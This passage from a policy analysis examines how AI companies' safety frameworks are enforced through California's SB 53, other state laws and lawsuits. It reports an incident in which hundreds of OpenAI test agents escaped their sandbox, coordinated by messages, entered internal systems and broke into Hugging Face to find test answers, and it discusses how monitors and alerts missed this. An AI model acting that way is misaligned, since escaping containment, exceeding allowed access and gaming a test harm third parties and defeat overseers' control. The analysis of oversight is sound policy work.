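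Who chooses the checker matters just as much. Anthropic selects the reviewers of its risk reports, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. California's announcement doesn't specify who will match developers with verifiers. If developers choose, they will be tempted to pick a lenient one. A register can exclude unqualified auditors more easily than lenient ones. The state could avoid this problem by assigning verifiers.

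METR's publication terms have varied between projects. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For the November study, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could reveal that it had done so. That right is valuable because readers might otherwise mistake a heavily cut report for a complete one.

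Anthropic has a serious reason for the November redactions, since publishing research methods could speed up its competitors. But that reason doesn't justify keeping the evidence from public officials, who could read it in confidence. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice already have to give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.

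## Enforcing commitments through state law and lawsuits

Unlike an outside evaluator, a state attorney general doesn't need an AI company's permission to ask for its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn of 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. A lawsuit can make a vague commitment more specific, because a judge must decide what the commitment required before deciding whether the company broke it.

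American plaintiffs have three main routes, and the court measures the company against something different in each.

| Route | What the court compares the company's conduct with | Who can sue | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its own published framework | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair competition law | Its public statements, other laws, and fairness to the public | Public prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property | An order to change its practices; up to $2,500 per violation if a prosecutor sues |
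| Negligence | What a reasonable company would have done | People who suffered harm | Compensation |

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP, or begun to. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text. Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

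- national and international standards, and best practices in the industry
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards
- reviews of those safeguards before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively itself
- assessments by outsiders
- updates to the framework
- the security of model weights
- serious incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

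California's provision on thresholds closely resembles the Seoul clause, but its definition of catastrophic risk gives a workable meaning to "severe", which the clause left open. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no probability, and it lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so "intolerable" and "adequately mitigated" remain as open as they were in the Seoul text.

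Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the law's definition of catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. This seems to overstate the definition's effect. The definition determines which dangers a framework must cover, not how careful the company must be about them, so a company that publishes weak safeguards and applies them faithfully has complied.

The law also requires companies to publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval.

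A company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. It has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Any of these violations carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith defence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

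The same amendments narrowed which incidents companies have to report. Companies normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures somebody. If a model breaks into another company's servers and nobody gets hurt, the developer has to report it only if it qualifies on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring and so materially increasing the risk of catastrophe.

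### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it largely into line with California's law. Some differences remain. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also has a dedicated oversight office, which could build expertise that generalist staff in an attorney general's office may lack.

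Illinois enacted its law, S.B. 315, in mid-2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which Illinois added audits. An auditor can find breaches that outsiders can't see. But if the auditor measures a company against the company's own framework, vague wording will make a breach as hard for the auditor to establish as it would be for a judge.

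The three laws could become a national standard in practice, since few companies will want a separate framework for each state. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may try to override some state AI laws. SB 53 partly allows for this by letting California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

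*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, promises to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, the company would put the model in one of three tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

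OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the reports on these models gave a tier for any of the four dangers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

If Midas has the facts right, OpenAI either broke a promise in its framework by never assigning the tiers, or assigned them and has to explain why it didn't publish them, because SB 53 requires the report on a new model to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework.

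OpenAI's best answer is probably that it did the assessments under another name. It rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with regulations. A judge might accept this answer for cyberattacks, since OpenAI rated Astra's risk there "critical", the highest level. The answer is weak for loss of control because, according to Midas, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

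Manipulation raises a different problem, because SB 53 defines a framework as a company's protocols for managing catastrophic risks and doesn't include manipulation in its list of incident types. The four dangers match those in the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI could argue that it made the promise about manipulation for European officials and that California can't enforce it. OpenAI could also escape liability for any model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, if there was one.

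The penalty would depend on how a court counts violations, which the law doesn't specify. The maximum would be $3 million if the court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted one for each missing tier. Midas can't ask a court to decide how to count them, because it has no right to sue for the penalty.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

OpenAI is in this position because its framework was specific. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider loss of control where appropriate", Midas would have had little to check. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it's "totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are", and that the law only requires them to follow those rules.

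An earlier dispute shows how ambiguous wording can help a company after it has acted. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by Midas that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a "high" cybersecurity rating, without safeguards the company's framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, it would be reasonable to read any real ambiguity against the company, as courts often do with contracts, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

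The incentive to be vague has limits, though. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the law's top category, and a much smaller share of OpenAI's, so few companies would rewrite a framework just to avoid it. Companies that signed the EU's code also have to define measurable risk tiers for European officials. If they publish one document for both purposes, California gets the same detail. A company can also legally drop a promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. OpenAI could have removed the tiers before releasing the next model, which would have been embarrassing but would have given the public useful information.

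*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California has to make early, and expects such choices to affect how the state manages risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and then verifies their claims. A vague framework defeats that purpose even if the company follows it, because officials learn nothing from its compliance.

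California doesn't have an obvious way to demand more detail. The only regulations SB 53 provides for are about federal rules on incident reporting. Bonta could argue that a framework that merely repeats the ten subjects doesn't "describe" the company's approach to them, and so isn't the document the law requires. A cleaner solution would be for the legislature to amend the law to require that each threshold come with a named test, the result that counts as crossing it, and what the company will then do. The company would still choose the threshold, but it would have to disclose its choice.

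### California v. OpenAI

Bonta's lawsuit followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. By 4 August, two weeks after that disclosure, a group of state attorneys general had warned the company in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and had asked it to preserve its records. Bonta filed his case in San Francisco on 16 November. By comparison, the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham more than two years after the last break-in there.

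The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance as legal grounds on its first page. Everything in the complaint is so far an allegation.

California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of these. Fraud is easier to prove under this law than in an ordinary fraud case, because the state must show only that the public was likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular person was deceived.

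The alleged deception concerns OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. Bonta alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI overlooked signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days afterward. He also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the case, the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

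If that argument succeeds, a voluntary framework becomes enforceable through a general law against deceptive business practices, whether or not SB 53 applies. But the exact wording of the assurances will matter, and the complaint's introduction only paraphrases them. Courts usually treat vague boasts, such as "world-class safety", as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on, whereas "We monitor every test continuously" is a factual claim that evidence can disprove. So under the law on deception, as under SB 53, companies that make specific promises face more legal risk.

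A public nuisance claim doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns what a company does to the public, not what it has promised. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to clean air or a clear road. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and argues that outsiders shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from it.

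Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, a California trial judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers, and Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law shouldn't be used to regulate products. OpenAI could argue that judges shouldn't use it to regulate AI research either. The state can reply that a break-in at another company's servers is more like pollution spreading onto a neighbor's land than a customer misusing a product.

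A violation of SB 53 could support a claim under the unfair competition law, although SB 53 is not one of the two grounds on the first page. A violation of almost any other law can count as "unlawful" under the unfair competition law, and SB 53 expressly leaves a company's other legal duties in place. The older law also has advantages for the state, because it has no good-faith defence like the one in SB 53 and it lets a judge order a company to change its conduct.

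Its penalty of $2,500 per violation could add up to more than $1 million, because a court may count every misleading message separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations of this law and a related one on advertising, at $1,250 each. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and to remove the danger.

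Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the hack OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. These improvements may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they don't rebut the claim that earlier assurances were misleading.

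### Four nonprofits and the word "intolerably"

Another case filed in San Francisco that month goes much further. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They argue that the companies predict harms but have no realistic plan to prevent them.

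Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and accuse the companies of assigning "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation. This is close to asking a judge to apply, under a different law, the Seoul clause in which the companies promised to say when risks would be intolerable. None of the companies has published a probability for that purpose, so the plaintiffs use Amodei's estimate instead.

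The nonprofits face obstacles that Bonta doesn't. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a judge may consider the future of the AI industry a question for legislators. The suit could also lead companies to say less about danger, because the complaint includes executives' honest estimates of it, and executives can avoid being quoted this way by refusing to give any.

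### Reasonable care and the tugboats without radios

The spokesman's remark about "every major AI lab" resembles an old defence in negligence cases, that the company did what everybody else does. To win a negligence claim, a person must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused them harm. Courts usually compare the company's conduct with the care a reasonable company would have taken in the same situation.

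American judges ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that an industry's common practice doesn't settle whether a company took reasonable care. Two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. These two tugs had no working radio receivers, which most tug owners didn't supply. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. Receivers were cheap compared with a lost cargo, and he wrote that although common practice is often reasonable, "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

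In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose constant monitoring of test agents costs $5 million a year, and unmonitored agents have a 2% yearly chance of causing $400 million in damage. The expected loss is $8 million, so a company that skips the monitoring is negligent, if monitoring would prevent all of the damage. If it would prevent only half, the expected saving is $4 million and the company may reasonably do without it.

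Judges and juries rarely have such exact figures, and nobody has a reliable estimate of P for an AI catastrophe. But the formula explains why a defence based on industry custom can fail. If every lab leaves its test agents unmonitored at weekends, that is evidence that monitoring is difficult or expensive, but the custom stops being a good excuse once somebody shows that monitoring is cheap.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force". It reasons that American courts ask what practice is reasonable, and that a published standard is evidence of what is reasonable. A plaintiff could show a jury NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ask why the company ignored it.

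This is right about the direction of the effect but probably overstates its strength. A standard is only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may find that a company was careful without following it. NIST's guidance also lets developers decide how much risk to accept, so it will help more in a case about a missing procedure than in one about a threshold that was too high. A lawyer could likewise present the Seoul commitments as the industry's own view of reasonable care, even though they aren't binding.

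Courts often let juries see a company's internal rules, but many don't treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself, because that would punish companies for holding themselves to a higher standard than the law requires. Negligence law therefore gives an AI company less reason to avoid detailed promises than SB 53 does.

Negligence law works badly for the largest risks. People can sue for compensation only after they have been harmed, and after a catastrophe the company may not have enough money to pay. A company that could never pay the full damages has too little financial reason to prevent the harm. Nuclear power has the same problem, and Kierans and colleagues describe how the United States dealt with it in 1957 by requiring insurance and capping liability. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic has warned prospective investors that the entire insurance industry may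 be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most of the AI cases about injured people concern chatbots, not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. In June 2026, Florida filed the first state lawsuit of this kind against OpenAI and Sam Altman. It accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November, Boone counted at least eight states with cases against the company. The states allege that ChatGPT has harmed children, given dangerous medical advice, and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

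Families began suing earlier. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls about a month later. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response at the time. A lawsuit can evidently change a product long before a judge rules, but the company then decides which change is enough.

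In another case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including negligence. The judge declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed claims that the app was a defective product only where they concerned its design. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what a reasonable company would have done when a teenager talked about suicide.

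These cases can still help interpret safety commitments. If courts decide that a chatbot is a product, that its maker owes a duty to people it may foreseeably harm, and that a user's own actions don't always excuse the maker, victims of an AI-assisted attack could use the same arguments. They would find it harder to prove causation, since an attacker may have used several models as well as a textbook.

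### What a prospectus adds

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in it, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation, so they have their own reason to check the company's safety claims.

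This may be why Anthropic's prospectus was more up to date about AI-accelerated research than its policy page, and why the company soon stopped warning that it might notice an acceleration too late and admitted that it had noticed one too late. American courts have treated the difference between warning of a problem and admitting it as important. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, the investors alleged, Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so.

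Anthropic's later announcement that it had met its threshold for such research relied partly on a forecast. Companies have some protection for opinions and forecasts, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honestly held opinion in a prospectus can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. An investor could therefore ask what Anthropic's forecast was based on.

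Investors' claims are a limited way of enforcing safety commitments because they protect only the people who bought shares, and the damages depend on how far the price fell. A company that plainly discloses that its model might cause a disaster has largely protected itself against shareholders' claims, but the disclosure does nothing to protect anyone else. SB 53, by contrast, doesn't count a fall in the value of shares towards its $1 billion damage threshold.

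### What settlements leave open

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and California's case against OpenAI may too. Pusateri said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". A settlement would probably produce specific requirements sooner than a trial. But the court wouldn't decide whether unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance or whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and the settlement's terms would bind only OpenAI. Other companies could study those terms for guidance, as privacy lawyers did with the FTC's orders, but they wouldn't know which terms the law required and which OpenAI accepted in exchange for something else.

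Bonta has already made one agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general allowed the company to restructure as a for-profit business on certain conditions, one of which was that a safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release. The agreement was fairly precise about who could stop a release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, running on experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released.

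A new settlement could avoid this by covering testing. For example, OpenAI could agree that its staff must be able to stop every test agent within five minutes, and that an outside assessor will check this without notice four times a year. The state could also insist on a published statement of agreed facts, including what OpenAI's monitoring missed and when. The settlement would not set a legal precedent, but other developers could no longer plausibly claim that the same failure was unforeseeable.

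## Rewriting commitments after an incident

An incident can make companies and governments rewrite a vague commitment within weeks, while a lawsuit over one can take years. The incident is a concrete case, so anyone who defends the old wording has to explain whether it covered what happened. People who had never read the commitment also start asking about it, and officials tend to promise them an answer by a certain date.

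A careful revision takes four steps:

1. Establish what happened, including who knew what and when.
2. Find the clause that should have applied.
3. Ask whether that clause was absent, vague or ignored.
4. Write a change that would have caught the case, and try it on the facts.

The remedy depends on whether the relevant clause was missing, vague, or clear but ignored. If it was missing, somebody has to write it. A vague clause may need a number, a test or a named decision-maker. If staff ignored a clear clause, adding another will probably achieve little without closer supervision or penalties.

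### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with weaker safeguards than customers get. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, explains that the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

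Early accounts of an accident are often wrong, and a commitment rewritten in response to them can address the wrong danger. After a TWA airliner exploded off New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress passed new security measures that October. Investigators concluded four years later that a fuel tank had exploded.

The first accounts of the OpenAI case also needed correcting. People initially believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but METR found that about 700 had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

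That conclusion changes which clauses are relevant. Rules about networks address a security failure, but misaligned behaviour also raises questions about training and the tasks themselves. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A rule about what an agent should do when a task seems impossible might therefore have helped as much as a stronger barrier.

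It is harder to establish what OpenAI's staff knew. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realize how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says it discovered the break-in through its own alert on 19 July, but California alleges that the company learned of it from Hugging Face.

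The outside investigation can't resolve whether people ignored a rule. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report is better evidence of what the agents did.

### Absent, vague or ignored

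Three decisions could have changed the outcome or revealed it sooner.

| Decision | What existed in July | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the agents' reasoning | Monitors on many training runs, but not on these evaluations | Absent, or ignored if California is right that OpenAI's framework promised continuous monitoring |
| Stopping the tests after a warning | An internal incident response plan | Probably vague, since OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run |
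| Telling the state | SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident | Absent |

The third verdict comes from Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. He testified on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Legislators had deliberately decided that a loss of control should generally count only if somebody is hurt, so officials couldn't make the hack count by interpreting the law differently.

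A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible in general, because officials who receive hundreds of minor reports may miss a serious one. But a definition of reportable incidents can leave out minor ones and still cover an attack on another company by hundreds of uncontrolled agents.

### OpenAI's promised changes

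OpenAI's August report contains two fairly precise new rules. The company now requires that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The monitoring rule would probably have covered the July tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in them and the research model mainly responsible was comparable in scale. But agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, during a training run. The rule could have missed this earliest warning, because a model partway through training might not yet have been as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

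The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an evaluation. On 27 June, staff looked at a genuine alert and judged that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false. However, the rule applies only to the "most severe" alerts, which the announcement doesn't define. If OpenAI put an alert like the June one in a lower category, its staff could make the same decision again.

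OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company refined them using hindsight from the incident, so they may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. Its other promises, such as "more isolated sandboxes", are harder to check.

None of these changes is legally binding on its own, though California could enforce them under SB 53 if OpenAI added them to its published framework. OpenAI has also changed its conduct by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

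### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to do so. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

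This wording closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, but small changes to the facts reveal its limits.

| What the agents do | Does the wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| Break into another company and copy private files | Yes |
| Take over part of the developer's own network | No, because there is no third party |
| Hijack a public website without exposing private information | Unclear |

The second case happened in July, since the agents also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's separate request for stronger protection of internal systems could fill that gap. The third case may have happened too. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Whether the proposed wording would cover that incident may depend on how broadly a court reads "could".

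### The executive order and the November report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". This instruction is the fourth step of a good revision, because it required the agency to find wording that would cover known cases.

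The agency also had to consider placing outside verifiers in AI labs, having them check companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order sets precise deadlines but binds only state agencies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order doesn't yet require a kill switch.

California released the resulting report on 18 November. Companies set the standards under SB 53, and the biggest change the report proposes is for the state to set baseline standards for all AI developers. The state would also require independent testing from training to deployment and verified plans for containing models, and it could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

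The governor's summary doesn't specify what the baseline standards would require or what counts as an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), praised the full report's detailed guidance on shutdowns. He also said the report included a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor, but the governor's office describes a power to cap it. Unlike a ban, which would restrict companies as soon as it became law, a power to cap would have no effect until an official used it.

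A state shutdown power would probably not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and it began doing so on 19 July, two days before it publicly disclosed its role, but nobody had recognised early enough that the tests should stop. California would therefore need monitoring and rapid reporting for the shutdown power to be useful. A report that arrives 15 days later would be too late for an attack that lasts less than a week.

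The recommendations are not binding until they become law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises", and has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

### The November statement and Anthropic's delay

Companies can also come under pressure without a dramatic event. In November 2026, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker, and that the organisers criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

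A general accusation doesn't provide facts for testing a new clause. But the organisers opposed the removal of a specific old clause, so readers can check whether Anthropic restored it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks, and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The decision covered only that model, so it didn't restore the old promise, and Anthropic didn't specify how it would judge whether its progress was satisfactory.

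Accounts differ on what the company delayed. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that it pushed back training. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) describes a delay to public release and limits on use by employees. The difference matters because a company may use a trained but unreleased model to help build the next one.

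Amodei also proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. His most specific proposal would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, but nobody can compel it to continue the trial. A law would also need to define "significantly more powerful."

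### What pressure caused and what merely followed

Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic had been moving technical staff to safety and security work for months, and earlier in the autumn he had called for embedded evaluators and a slower pace. The announcement came less than two weeks after the statement, so the criticism may have affected its timing, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

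The break-in has a clearer influence on some of the other changes.

| Change | Reason to credit the break-in | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring and 30-minute rules | OpenAI says it was responding to the incident | It also cites the abilities of its next model, Astra |
| OpenAI's proposed amendment | The wording closely matches the July attack | A stricter law would also bind its rivals |
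| California's executive order | It cites agents that hacked other companies | It also cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons |
| Proposals for audits and shutdowns | The order asked for advice on both | A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 contained both |
| New laws on verifiers and auditors | Newsom signed them two months later | Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025 |

The vetoed bill was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Whether or not he is right, audits and kill switches had been proposed before the incident, which made them easier to propose again.

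Research on gun policy shows a similar pattern. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared American states over time and estimated that a mass shooting led to 15% more firearm bills the following year in the state where it happened. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. The study found no significant effect on laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures.

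The gun policy figures suggest that an event can put an issue on the agenda without determining the response, though they may not carry over to AI because gun policy is unusually partisan. After the summer's hacking incidents, California proposed mandatory oversight, while the White House agreed to an accord that relies on companies to police themselves.

### Rules for the last accident

Ziosi describes a dilemma in which lawmakers who act soon after an incident risk entrenching ineffective policies, while those who wait leave people exposed to the danger. Haste also favours proposals that were written before the incident. For example, the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had put several old corporate governance proposals into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, even though most existing studies gave little reason to expect them to work.

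A rule that addresses one accident can contribute to another. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, lawmakers required ships to carry more. The owners of the *Eastland*, an unstable Great Lakes steamer, added boats and rafts in July 1915. Later that month, the ship rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton concluded that the extra weight had helped capsize it.

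The danger is that OpenAI closes the routes its agents used without making them less likely to look for others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company considers the problem "mostly prosaic". This is a little harsh, since OpenAI also promised to train agents to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it acknowledged that future incidents may look different. But checking that a company has installed a barrier is easier than checking that it has changed how a model behaves, so outside pressure may favour barriers.

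### Promises that fade

Attention to a danger tends to decline if nothing else happens. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), a study of flood insurance in the United States by the economist Justin Gallagher, found that the number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to its earlier level. The risk of flooding hadn't necessarily fallen. Legislators and executives are in a different position from households, but they also have to choose what to worry about.

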